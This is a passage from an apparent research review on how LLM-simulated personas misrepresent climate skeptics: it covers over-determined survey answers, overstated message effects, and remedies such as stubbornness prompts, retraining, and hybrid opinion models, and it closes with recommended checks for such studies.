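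Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured these two effects separately. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the answers to 15 attitude questions on topics such as trust, immigration and climate. The table uses a scale on which the variance of people's answers is 1. Each model's total variance is calculated from two published figures, by dividing the variance explained by the persona on this scale by the share of the model's own variance that the persona explains (0.617/0.695 = 0.89 for Gemini).

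| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

A person's profile explains about a fifth of the variation in real answers. In simulated answers, the profile produces two to three times as much variation, while most of the variation it doesn't explain disappears. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Gemini's total variance is close to the human figure, so checking only total variance would miss most of the problem.

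Running the same persona several times does not restore the missing variety. Answers varied across runs by only 12% as much as the unexplained part of people's answers. The simulated answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were (a correlation of 0.59 for Gemini, against 0.44 for people), but they correlated at only 0.28 with the answers of the individuals behind the profiles.

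Kim and colleagues' results show a weaker form of the same pattern. After accounting for differences between questions and models, demographic characteristics explain 23% of the variation in Americans' climate answers and 38% of the variation in the simulated ones. But the models narrowed the gap between liberals and moderates. Over-determination explains how compression and an exaggerated extreme can occur together, but not why the models exaggerated only the very conservative end. That may be because very conservative climate skeptics appear often in political writing, which gives models a vivid stereotype to draw on.

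### Opinions that fit together too neatly

A simulated skeptic can also be too consistent. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models' answers to 52 attitude questions with answers from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They measured how much of the variation in all the answers a single score could capture. If everyone's opinions lined up perfectly from left to right, one score would capture all of the variation.

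When k questions all correlate with each other at r, the best single score captures a share of

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

If four questions are equally correlated with one another, the main dimension of opinion explains 40% of the variation in answers when the correlation is 0.2 and 70% when it is 0.6. Barrie and Cerina found that the personas' attitudes were substantially more correlated than people's, and that the models relied too heavily on the main dimension and lacked the secondary patterns present in real answers. Removing the influence of demographic traits weakened the correlations far more for personas than for people, which suggests that much of the excess correlation comes from models using those traits to predict everything else about a persona.

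The European personas had a similar fault. By a standard measure, people's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten separate dimensions of opinion, while the simulated answers varied along about five.

This matters for climate rejection because its forms are only loosely connected. A real skeptic may doubt that humans are warming the planet but trust scientists on most other subjects and want solar panels. A skeptical persona built around one dominant dimension would probably also distrust scientists and oppose solar panels. A campaign that tested a message about solar power on such personas could wrongly conclude that it won't persuade skeptics. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) argues that researchers should count it as a failure when simulated data has a cleaner structure than the human data.

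#### Belief in climate misinformation

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found the same tidiness in simulated belief in climate misinformation. They used a survey in which 377 Americans rated how much they believed each of three misleading memes about climate change and how willing they were to share it. The models received text descriptions of the memes and a profile of each participant, which included trust in science, political leaning, social media use and details of the people they discussed things with.

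| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and sharing | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Share of variation in belief explained by the profile | 10% | 72–76% |
| Share of variation in sharing explained by the profile | 21% | 73–75% |

People share claims they don't believe, for example to amuse friends or signal which side they are on, and keep quiet about claims they do believe. In the simulation, believing a claim and sharing it almost always went together.

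The simulated people's beliefs also depended mostly on their own attitudes and habits. Removing information about their personal contacts from the analysis made little or no difference to how well it predicted their answers, whereas in the human data both kinds of information mattered. Choi and colleagues found that the reasoning that models wrote out before answering often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom mentioned personal contacts. A simulation of how denial spreads would therefore underestimate the influence of friends and family.

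The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before calculating these figures, which removes random variation and so raises correlations. Replacing images with text may also have removed some of what made the memes funny or worth sharing.

### What consensus messages do to real people

Surveys measure current opinion, but campaigners usually need to know what will change it. They have often tested consensus messages, which tell people how strongly climate scientists agree. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* that learning about this agreement leads people to other beliefs about climate. In their experiment with 1,104 Americans, raising people's estimates of scientific agreement strengthened their own belief in climate change.

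*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,488 people who read a consensus message with 3,512 who did not. The readers' estimates of scientific agreement were 0.47 standard deviations higher, and the effect was positive in every country. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader gave a higher estimate than about 68% of non-readers.

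That effect on what people think scientists believe is clear, but it is harder to change what people believe themselves, as Czarnek and colleagues found with the consensus statement in their dialogue trial.

### Correct averages and wrong effects

The effect of a message is usually summarized as an average treatment effect. Researchers assign people at random to read the message or not, then subtract one group's average answer from the other's:

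average treatment effect = average with the message − average without it.

Suppose people who read a message rate their belief in climate change at 87 out of 100 on average, and people who don't read it average 85, so the effect is 2 points. A simulation of the same experiment might give the following results.

| | Without the message | With the message | Overall average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
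| Real people | 85 | 87 | 86 | 2 |
| Simulated people | 81 | 91 | 86 | 10 |

If the groups are the same size, the simulation matches the overall average exactly but overstates the effect fivefold, because its two errors cancel out in the average and add together in the effect.

Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their data came from 59,508 participants in 62 countries in an experiment that Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues published as *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). Each participant read one of 11 climate messages or none. Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answer as each participant. The prompt described the participant's background, politics and possessions, gave their estimate of the share of climate scientists who have concluded that humans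 are changing the climate, and included the message if they had read one.

All three models predicted average belief in climate change to within 0.24 to 0.65 percentage points. Always guessing 86 would also have worked well, because average belief was 85.7 out of 100 and differed little from country to country. The models' predictions of individuals' belief were off by 16 to 18 points.

Their predictions of effects were much worse. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. "Trees" refers to an online task through which participants could have up to eight trees planted, with scores rescaled to 0–100.

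| | Belief | Policy support | Trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.5 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 9.2 |

An error of 6.5 to 12.5 points on belief is very large, because an average that starts near 86 can rise by only 14.

However, the regression had a major advantage because Li and Ji fitted it to the answers of people who had read each message, while the language models were given no results. It shows that the effects can be predicted from existing data on a message, but it couldn't forecast the effect of a new one. A fairer baseline would predict that no message has any effect, so its error would equal the true effect. Some of the error also comes from the human data. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each combination has only about 80 people,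 so even a perfect forecast would sometimes appear wrong.

Countries where the models predicted individual answers well were usually not the ones where they predicted the effects of messages well. For belief, the two kinds of error correlated only weakly across countries (0.22). Only Saudi Arabia and Venezuela ranked in the top ten for both kinds of accuracy. Checking a simulation against an existing survey is therefore a poor way to find out whether it can predict the effects of messages.

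#### Which messages the models overrate

Li and Ji also report the direction of GPT-4o-mini's errors. One kind of message tries to persuade by argument, another by asking people to imagine or feel something, and the third by appealing to what their group does or values.

| Kind of message | Belief | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, including the consensus message | +8.1 | +5.5 |
| Imagination and emotion, such as a letter from one's future self | +10.1 | +6.2 |
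| Group norms and values | +3.3 | +3.8 |

The simulated people were too easily persuaded in every case. Li and Ji suggest that models do worst on imagination exercises because most of the effect happens in the reader's mind and leaves little trace in writing.

To see what the model was responding to, the researchers weakened the consensus message. In the original, 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. The weakened version keeps the 99% figure but describes the causes as "still under study". This change reduced the overestimate by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. GPT-4o-mini was evidently responding too strongly to the argument itself, since the mere mention of scientists would have had the same effect in both versions.

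Asking the models to reason first about a person's values and sense of responsibility also reduced the overestimate for messages based on argument, to 2.7 points for belief and 0.6 for policy support. But it strengthened a link between belief and action that was already too strong. In the human data, belief in climate change hardly predicted how many trees a person had planted (a correlation of 0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's ordinary predictions and 0.75 with the added reasoning.

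The models did considerably better on the 27-country trial of consensus messages, with an average error of about 2 points whichever prompt Li and Ji used. That trial measured different outcomes, including people's estimates of scientific agreement, which the message directly changes, and its profiles included trust in climate scientists. Either difference could have helped. In a third trial, which tried to protect people in 12 countries against climate disinformation, the error was 26.5 points with the ordinary prompt and 4.3 with the added reasoning. A good result in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same models will do well in another.

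All three models are small versions of systems that newer ones have replaced, so the exact errors may not apply to current models. But other models have overestimated effects too. Chidichimo and colleagues describe work by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which models' predictions correlated strongly with the effects found in real experiments but were consistently too large.

#### Right-leaning respondents

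Respondents' politics made the largest difference to how well GPT-4o-mini predicted effects. Li and Ji report that two improved prompts reduced its errors more for right-leaning respondents than for left-leaning ones. The difference was 7.7 points for showing the model answers from similar people and 5.8 points for adding reasoning.

These figures measure improvement, not the size of the original errors. Without help, GPT-4o-mini was most likely worst at predicting how right-leaning people react, since larger errors leave more room for improvement. Claude showed a similar pattern. With Gemini, showing similar people's answers improved predictions more for left-leaning respondents, and the effect of the added reasoning did not clearly differ between the groups. The captions of the supplementary tables seem to be swapped, because the caption on the table with these figures describes them as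 errors in individual answers.

#### Too persuadable, or drawn to the truth?

All 11 messages encouraged concern about climate change, so the simulated people's strong reactions could come from consensus drift or from the models overestimating the effect of any message. A message against the science would help to separate these explanations. If simulated people moved just as far toward denial after reading that the sun is warming the planet, the models would be overestimating messages in general. Li and Ji wrote a version of the consensus message that blames natural cycles, but they measured the change in error, which doesn't show how far the simulated people moved or in which direction.

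### How this would mislead a campaign

Suppose a campaign spends $1 on each person it reaches with a consensus message. In its simulation, the message raises belief by 10 points on average, so each point costs 10 cents per person. If the true effect is 2 points, each point costs 50 cents, and the campaign has a fifth of the impact the simulation predicted.

The simulation could also lead the campaign to choose the wrong message, because GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effects of some kinds of message much more than others. If it had exaggerated every effect by the same factor, the best message in the simulation would still be the best in reality. For example, a message about changing social norms might truly raise belief by 4 points and a letter-writing exercise by 1. Adding the model's average error for each category gives predicted effects of 7.3 and 11.1 points, so the campaign would pick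 the exercise.

Exaggerated effects also cause problems for a campaign that first runs a small trial with real people. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 times the variance of their answers, divided by the square of the expected effect. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, a trial designed to detect a 10-point effect needs 16 × 625/100 = 100 people per group. If the true effect is only 2 points, the trial needs 2,500 per group. With 100 per group, it would probably find no significant effect, and the campaign might abandon a message that works.

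Simulations could lead a campaign to make two opposite mistakes with very conservative audiences. A simulated survey may put these people further from moderates than they really are, so the campaign could decide there is no point in talking to people it might have reached. A simulated message test may overstate how easily they change their minds, and the campaign could spend heavily on them and see little change.

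## Ways to keep a simulated skeptic skeptical

A campaign could avoid these mistakes if its simulated skeptics resisted evidence about as much as real skeptics do. Researchers have tried rewriting the prompt, adding beliefs to the persona, retraining the model, and storing the agent's opinion outside the model. Several of these clearly reduce drift or convergence. Few studies have checked whether the agents then behave like people, and there is hardly any such evidence on climate.

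### Telling agents to be stubborn

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. In their 2023 experiment, Chuang and colleagues repeated the discussions with a weak and a strong instruction to show confirmation bias. In the weak version, they told each agent that it would be more likely to believe information that supported its beliefs and less likely to believe information that contradicted them. In the strong version, they told it to believe only supporting information and to "completely dismiss" the rest.

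The table shows the results with cumulative memory. D is the spread of the final opinions. The last column is the pull toward the truth, calculated from the two framings as before.

| Topics and instruction | D, false framing | D, true framing | Pull toward truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 topics, none | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| All 15 topics, weak | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| All 15 topics, strong | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
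| Global warming, none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Global warming, weak | 1.08 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Global warming, strong | 1.55 | 1.83 | 0.25 |

The strong instruction more than doubled the final spread of opinion (D) across all topics and removed most of the drift on global warming. But the groups began with plenty of disagreement, and D would have stayed at 1.41 (1.49 by the paper's own definition) if no agent had changed its opinion. With the strong instruction, D averaged over the 15 topics ended slightly below this baseline under the false framing and slightly above it under the true one. The instruction therefore seems mainly to have preserved existing disagreement, a weaker effect than the fragmentation Chuang and colleagues describe.

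On global warming, the strong instruction made some agents more extreme, rather than only holding them in place. Opinions can only be whole numbers from −2 to +2, so the published average and spread (D) limit which opinions the ten agents can have ended with. With the strong instruction and the true framing, the average was 0.20 and D was 1.83, so the squares of the ten opinions add up to 10 × (1.83² + 0.20²) ≈ 34. That total requires eight agents at the extremes and two at +1 or −1. Only four agents started at the extremes, so at least four milder ones moved there. With the hoax wording, five or six agents ended at the extremes.

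The same calculation gives discouraging results for the weak instruction. With the hoax wording, six agents ended at −2, one at −1, two at 0 and one at +1. Two agents started out firmly convinced that warming is a hoax, but neither was by the end.

The weak instruction failed to keep committed doubters skeptical, while the strong one made mild opinions more extreme. The human groups in *DEBATE* showed neither effect, since their private disagreement shrank slightly. Those people discussed other topics on a different scale, but nothing in their behavior suggests that ordinary conversation drives most people to extremes.

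The effect also depends on the model. On the science topics with GPT-4, the weak instruction hardly changed D (from 0.78 to 0.81 under the false framing), while the strong one raised it to 1.50. With Vicuna, even the strong instruction raised D only from 0.62 to 0.73. It also moved the Vicuna agents' average opinion of the false theories from −0.38 to +0.49, which was higher than their average for true statements (+0.33). A prompt tuned on one model may therefore work quite differently on another.

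Chuang and colleagues do not report the most useful test, which would give the strong instruction to a unanimous group of hoax believers, so it is unclear whether such a group would stay unanimous.

### Whether the instruction assumes its own result

If a researcher tells agents to dismiss contrary evidence and they keep disagreeing, the researcher may have learned only that the agents follow instructions. This is a serious objection if the goal was to learn whether people resist evidence.

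Defenders can reply that researchers who build classic models also write confirmation bias into the equation and then study its effect on a group. They still learn something, because it is hard to predict whether a given amount of individual bias will produce two camps, several clusters or slow agreement.

The reply is reasonable, but an equation has two advantages over a prompt. First, its bias has a known size, which a researcher can change in small steps and fit to data, whereas the phrase "more likely to believe" has no fixed strength, as results from GPT-4 and Vicuna show. Second, an equation has no built-in tendency toward the scientific consensus on climate. A prompt leaves the model's tendency toward the truth in place and adds an opposing bias, so the outcome depends on both.

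Human data could make the exercise less circular. A researcher could try several prompt wordings, choose the one whose agents kept their opinions as often as the participants in one experiment did, and then use it to predict the results of a second experiment. A good prediction would be informative because the researcher chose the prompt without seeing those results.

Even a well-chosen instruction would be crude because it applies to every source alike, whereas some real skeptics would accept a claim from a source they trust but reject the same claim from a newspaper.

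### Giving the persona a related belief

Another approach is to tell the model more about what the person thinks. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Factor analysis sorted the statements into nine groups of beliefs that tend to go together, such as supernatural claims or partisan disputes in the US.

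The team built an agent for each participant, gave it the person's demographic details and opinion on one statement, then asked for its opinion on the others. With demographic details alone, ChatGPT's average error was 1.70 points, no better than when it was told only to play a real person (1.68). Adding one belief from the same group as the question lowered the error to 1.34. For example, an agent told that its character believes some people can talk to the dead became more likely to say that people can project their souls out of their bodies. Adding a belief from a different group barely changed the error (1.67).

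Simple repetition doesn't explain the gain. When Chuang and colleagues also gave each belief in reverse, so that every agent saw one statement labeled "true" and its opposite labeled "false", the error rose only to 1.41.

The results are less encouraging for climate. The survey's two climate statements, that human activity is warming the globe and that the climate is rapidly growing warmer, both belong to the partisan group. For that group, the added belief was an opinion on whether states with stricter gun laws have fewer gun deaths.

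| Model | Supernatural, no belief | Supernatural, related belief | Partisan, no belief | Partisan, related belief | Partisan, unrelated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.58 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.82 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.36 | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.32 | 1.87 |

The partisan columns average over five statements, only two of them about climate, so the gain on climate alone may be larger or smaller. One likely reason for the small gain is that the profiles already included each person's party, and an opinion on gun laws adds little to that. This can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT's partisan answers were hardly better with the profile than without it (1.41 against 1.43).

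Adding an unrelated belief to a persona made the partisan answers less accurate in all four models, by 0.42 points in Llama. Giving a persona miscellaneous opinions to make it feel more real may therefore make its answers less accurate.

For a climate persona, it makes sense to use a belief much closer to the subject than gun control, taken from a real person's survey answers. Someone who thinks warming is mostly natural should answer later questions differently from someone who thinks climate scientists exaggerate to win grants. But a single stated belief could influence too many of the persona's other beliefs. Simulated opinions already correlate more strongly with one another than real ones do, so a researcher who adds beliefs should check the correlations between answers as well as the average error.

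This study shows that a stated belief improves the agents' survey answers. Because the agents never talked to each other, it doesn't show whether the belief would persist after many contrary tweets.

*DEBATE* offers some evidence that simulated groups keep more of their disagreement when each agent's starting opinion and first post stay in its memory. In groups run by GPT-4o mini, the standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.32 with both in memory and by 0.59 when Chuang and colleagues removed them. Keeping the assigned opinion in every prompt is therefore an easy and worthwhile precaution.

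In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), each agent must justify its position before writing each post, based on its initial opinion and a sample of other agents' posts. This repeated reminder should slow the drift, but it also works against real persuasion, because an agent that changes its mind in round three will still read in round four that it holds its old opinion.

### Retraining on messages from Telegram

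Prompts don't change the model's own stance, but retraining can. Brockers and colleagues showed this by training versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages. They first used GPT-4o mini to rate about 30,000 climate messages by opinion. An agent assigned strong disagreement then ran on the version trained on the 725 messages closest to that view.

To measure the effect, the team gave its equation five attractors instead of one, so that agents with different assigned opinions could drift toward different opinions. In Llama, Qwen, GPT-4o-mini and DolphinMixtral, the attractor did not correlate with the assigned opinion. In ordinary Mixtral, it rose somewhat with the assigned opinion but was never negative. In the retrained versions, it rose much more steeply, so the "strongly disagree" agents had a negative attractor.

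In the earlier example, a denier at −2 talks to a believer at +2. The partner's pull starts at an invented strength of 0.25 and topic bias at 0.5, and both halve after each round. When both agents had an attractor at +2, the denier jumped to +1 in the first round. If retraining instead places the denier's attractor at −2, topic bias has no effect in the first round because each agent starts at its own attractor, and their pull on each other moves them to −1 and +1. In the second round, the believer pulls the denier up by 0.125 × 2 = 0.25, and topic bias pulls it down by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The denier therefore stays at −1, a milder position that still rejects the climate findings.

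In this example, all of the denier's change in position comes from the conversation. This fits the results of Brockers and colleagues, who report stronger interaction in the retrained Mixtral than in the ordinary one, but only as a trend.

This is the most convincing demonstration so far that a simulated climate denier can have a stance of its own. But it doesn't compare the agents with real deniers, so nobody knows which group resists arguments more, and the agents' resistance depends on choices such as the number of training steps. People who post about climate on public Telegram channels are also likely to be more committed than the typical doubter in a survey. Using them to represent every skeptic would stop simulated skeptics from being persuaded too easily, but would make them too radical.

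Using a separate version of the model for each opinion also makes it difficult to simulate a change of mind. An agent that has been persuaded still runs on the denier's version, which keeps pulling it back toward denial. Brockers and colleagues themselves warn that retraining makes it harder to tell the effects of discussion from artifacts of the training messages, and to reproduce studies.

### Training on whole conversations

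The training in *DEBATE* avoids some of these problems because it teaches models how people respond to each other, whatever their opinions. Each example pairs a participant's profile, starting opinion and conversation so far with the message that person wrote next. For the test on new groups, Chuang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 17,000 such examples. They repeated the procedure with two other small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B.

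Each model was tested on new groups discussing familiar topics, and on 32 topics absent from the training data. The table shows the change in the standard deviation of private opinions. A more negative number means the group lost more of its disagreement.

| | New groups, before training | New groups, after training | New topics, before training | New topics, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
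| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.58 | −0.08 | −0.67 | −0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.62 | −0.20 |
| People | −0.10 | – | −0.08 | – |

On familiar topics, Llama and Qwen ended up converging slightly less than people did, but Mistral still lost more than twice as much disagreement as people. On new topics, all three models improved a great deal, but Qwen's groups still lost almost four times as much disagreement as human groups, and Mistral's lost two and a half times as much. A researcher who trains a model on conversations about other subjects and then simulates a climate discussion should expect results like those for new topics.

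A simulated group can also converge by the right amount while its individual members' opinions are wrong. Training greatly reduced Llama's average error in predicting a person's final private opinion, from 1.8 points to about 1.0 on a scale from 1 to 6, but an error of one point is still enough to confuse someone who leans toward disagreeing with someone who leans toward agreeing. Errors were also larger when agents had to continue from their own earlier messages, as they always do in a climate simulation, than when the program supplied the real conversation.

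Training did not improve every measure. Before training, public posts by Llama's groups on new topics already converged about as much as people's did (−0.10 against −0.11). After training, they converged slightly less (−0.08). For Mistral, the error in predicting each group's public convergence on new topics rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81.

These results concern convergence, not drift toward the science. The published figures combine all the topics in each test, so they don't show whether a climate denier simulated by a trained model would still drift toward accepted facts when every other agent is a denier too. Running the unanimous group from the 2023 experiment on one of these models would be a simple test.

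### Releasing models trained for denial

A model that plays a climate denier convincingly can also write denialist posts for someone who wants to publish them. The danger is greatest when a model is trained to express a single opinion, as in the Telegram experiment, and smaller when it is trained on *DEBATE*'s conversations, which include every side.

Prompts can also be misused, though the problem is milder. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a TikTok comment in the style of a particular kind of speaker while keeping the same type of misinformation. Researchers need such variations to study how false claims change as they spread, but a propagandist could use them to make one claim look like the opinion of many people.

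How much harm releasing a retrained model adds is debatable. The Telegram messages were already public, adapting a model to 725 of them takes little computing power, and several existing models will produce arguments for a conspiracy theory when asked, so withholding one small retrained model would not stop a determined group. But a finished model reduces the effort and skill needed, and one trained to sound like an ordinary commenter may be harder to spot than a prompted chatbot.

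*DEBATE* makes its data openly available and relies mainly on documentation and the removal of personal details as safeguards, without restricting access. In *Beyond Demographics*, the agents could only choose a rating from a fixed list, so they had no way to write harmful text. The fixed list has no drawback when a study needs only opinions. When a study needs written messages, a team could publish its code, its fitted attractors and a sample of the conversations so that others can check most of the work, and share the retrained model only with researchers who ask for it.

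### Choosing a base model, or asking a different question

Base models are better than post-trained models at answering survey questions as one person at a time, so they seem well suited to simulating skeptics.

The evidence covers only single answers, though. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave conversations between agents, and climate as a topic, to future work. Conversations are harder for a base model because the model continues the whole transcript, so it may write the other speaker's next line or drift into a different kind of document. The developers of the most capable systems also don't release their base models, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

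In some papers on simulated opinion, including *DEBATE*, "base" means the model before the researchers retrained it. Those models had already been instruction-tuned, so their results are not evidence about models trained only to continue text.

Researchers who can only use a post-trained model could ask it *about* skeptics instead of having it play one. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, when Claude Opus 4.6 estimated how groups had answered economic questions, its error was 0.267, well below the 0.415 of the best base model playing individuals. The prompt in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* takes a similar approach to climate, describing a kind of speaker and asking whether that speaker would agree with, hesitate about or reject a claim.

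Asking a model about skeptics in the third person avoids the ambiguity of asking an agent for its "honest belief". But the model then no longer speaks as a skeptic, so this method suits surveys better than discussions. Even a model that correctly estimates what skeptics think today may be wrong about what would change their minds.

### Storing the opinion outside the model

The remaining remedy is to go back to the classic models, in which a program stores each agent's opinion as a number and updates it with a fixed equation, and to use the language model only to write the messages. The idea is older than ChatGPT. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes an early example by Gregor Betz in which GPT-2 put agents' opinions into words.

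Recent simulations differ in how they combine a language model with explicit rules for opinion change. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), each agent has a stored opinion and level of stubbornness. The language model writes a post to match the opinion, and readers' new opinions depend on the post, their old opinions and their stubbornness. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) uses bounded confidence, a rule under which agents respond only to opinions fairly close to their own. In *Social Opinions Prediction Utilizes Fusing Dynamics Equation with LLM-based Agents* (2024), the language model proposes an attitude, a grid-based equation constrains it, and a coefficient sets how much influence each has.

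Using an equation to update a stored opinion solves part of the problem. If no term in the equation refers to the truth, the update rule itself can't make the opinion drift toward the science. But the model still writes the messages, so its tendency to favor the consensus can enter the simulation through them.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how accurately agents' messages convey their stances. Each stance is stored as a probability outside the language model, and the program logs every change, so the stance a speaker held can be compared with the one its message conveyed to listeners. The messages systematically distorted the speakers' stances in every model tested. The belief layer still gave the researchers some control, because when they set one of its parameters to different values, they could recover the correct order of those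 values from the agents' behavior after everything had passed through language.

Even a modest distortion in each message can add up. Suppose ten agents all start at +2 on the theory that warming is a hoax, and at each step one agent reads a message and moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the opinion it expresses. If the language model hedges so that every message reads one point lower than its writer's opinion, each step lowers the group's average by *a*/10. With *a* at 0.25, 100 steps lower the average by 2.5 points, from +2 to −0.5. The group now leans slightly against the hoax theory, even though the update rule does not depend on whether the theory is true.

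Lowering a would slow this down, and a realistic value can be estimated from human data. *DEBATE* includes a classic averaging rule fitted to its participants, in which a person's private opinion moved about 7.6% of the way toward their partner's public opinion in each round. With that value, the ten agents would fall by only 0.76 points, to 1.24. The estimate comes from Americans discussing many subjects, so climate skeptics may well be harder to move. The rule also exaggerated convergence, shrinking the spread of public opinions by 0.37, compared with 0.08 in the human groups.

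The program can also have a second model score each message before anyone reads it, and request a new message if the score is too far from the writer's stored opinion. Alternatively, it could pass the stored number straight to the reader. This would remove the distortion completely, but the text would no longer affect the simulation, which would then be a classic numerical model with text added.

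Researchers can use a hybrid model whose equation uses only a message's score to explore how doubt spreads through a network, but not to learn which of two equally strong messages a skeptic would find more convincing. Classic models have the same weakness, which language models were meant to fix.

*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a different kind of hybrid, in which a few hundred influential users run entirely on language models and a much larger population of ordinary users follows one of five classic equations. The main aim is to limit running time, which should depend only on the number of influential users. The designers also expect the hybrid to match real changes in opinion on social media better than equations alone. But it doesn't protect against consensus drift, because if the influential users drift toward the science, the ordinary users will tend to follow them.

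### What a study should report

No remedy is reliable enough for readers to assume it worked, so a study that simulates skeptics should show how its agents behave under a few simple checks. All but the last of these checks need only extra runs.

1. **The default stance.** The researcher asks the model the study's own questions without a persona, several times. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), a simulation of political discussions on Reddit, includes a run of this kind. GPT-4 received the usual prompt without the comment history of the person it was imitating, which shows what the history contributes.
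2. **Runs without interaction.** Agents with personas answer the same questions the same number of times but read nothing. A second version, in which they write posts but read none, would separate the effect of writing from the effect of other agents.
3. **Reversed wording and reversed groups.** Half the runs use the opposite statement, to expose any general habit of agreeing or disagreeing, and a unanimous group of skeptics has a matching group of believers.
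4. **Exposure.** The study reports how many messages each agent read between measurements. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), opinions seemed to change less often in larger groups. The likely reason is that the program surveyed agents every 250 steps, by which time fewer members of a large group had had a chance to read or write anything.
5. **Human comparison data.** People answer the same questions on the same scale, before and after reading the same messages.

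A hybrid also needs a check that its messages express the stored opinions. Any study that scores text automatically should also have people score a sample. In *DEBATE*, human raters confirmed on 20 groups that the agents' final opinions had converged more than people's. The spread fell by 0.33 among agents and 0.11 among people, so the automatic scorer had not created the difference.

Human data are the expensive part of testing a remedy, but they are needed to tell whether it has worked. The first four checks can show that a skeptic's opinion comes from the persona and not from the model, but only human data can show how often a skeptic should give way. The comparison should use people whose answers played no role in choosing the prompt or training the model, and it should include a simple baseline which predicts that nobody changes their mind. Many people don't, so this baseline is often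 hard to beat, and a simulation that does no better has added nothing to the survey it started from.
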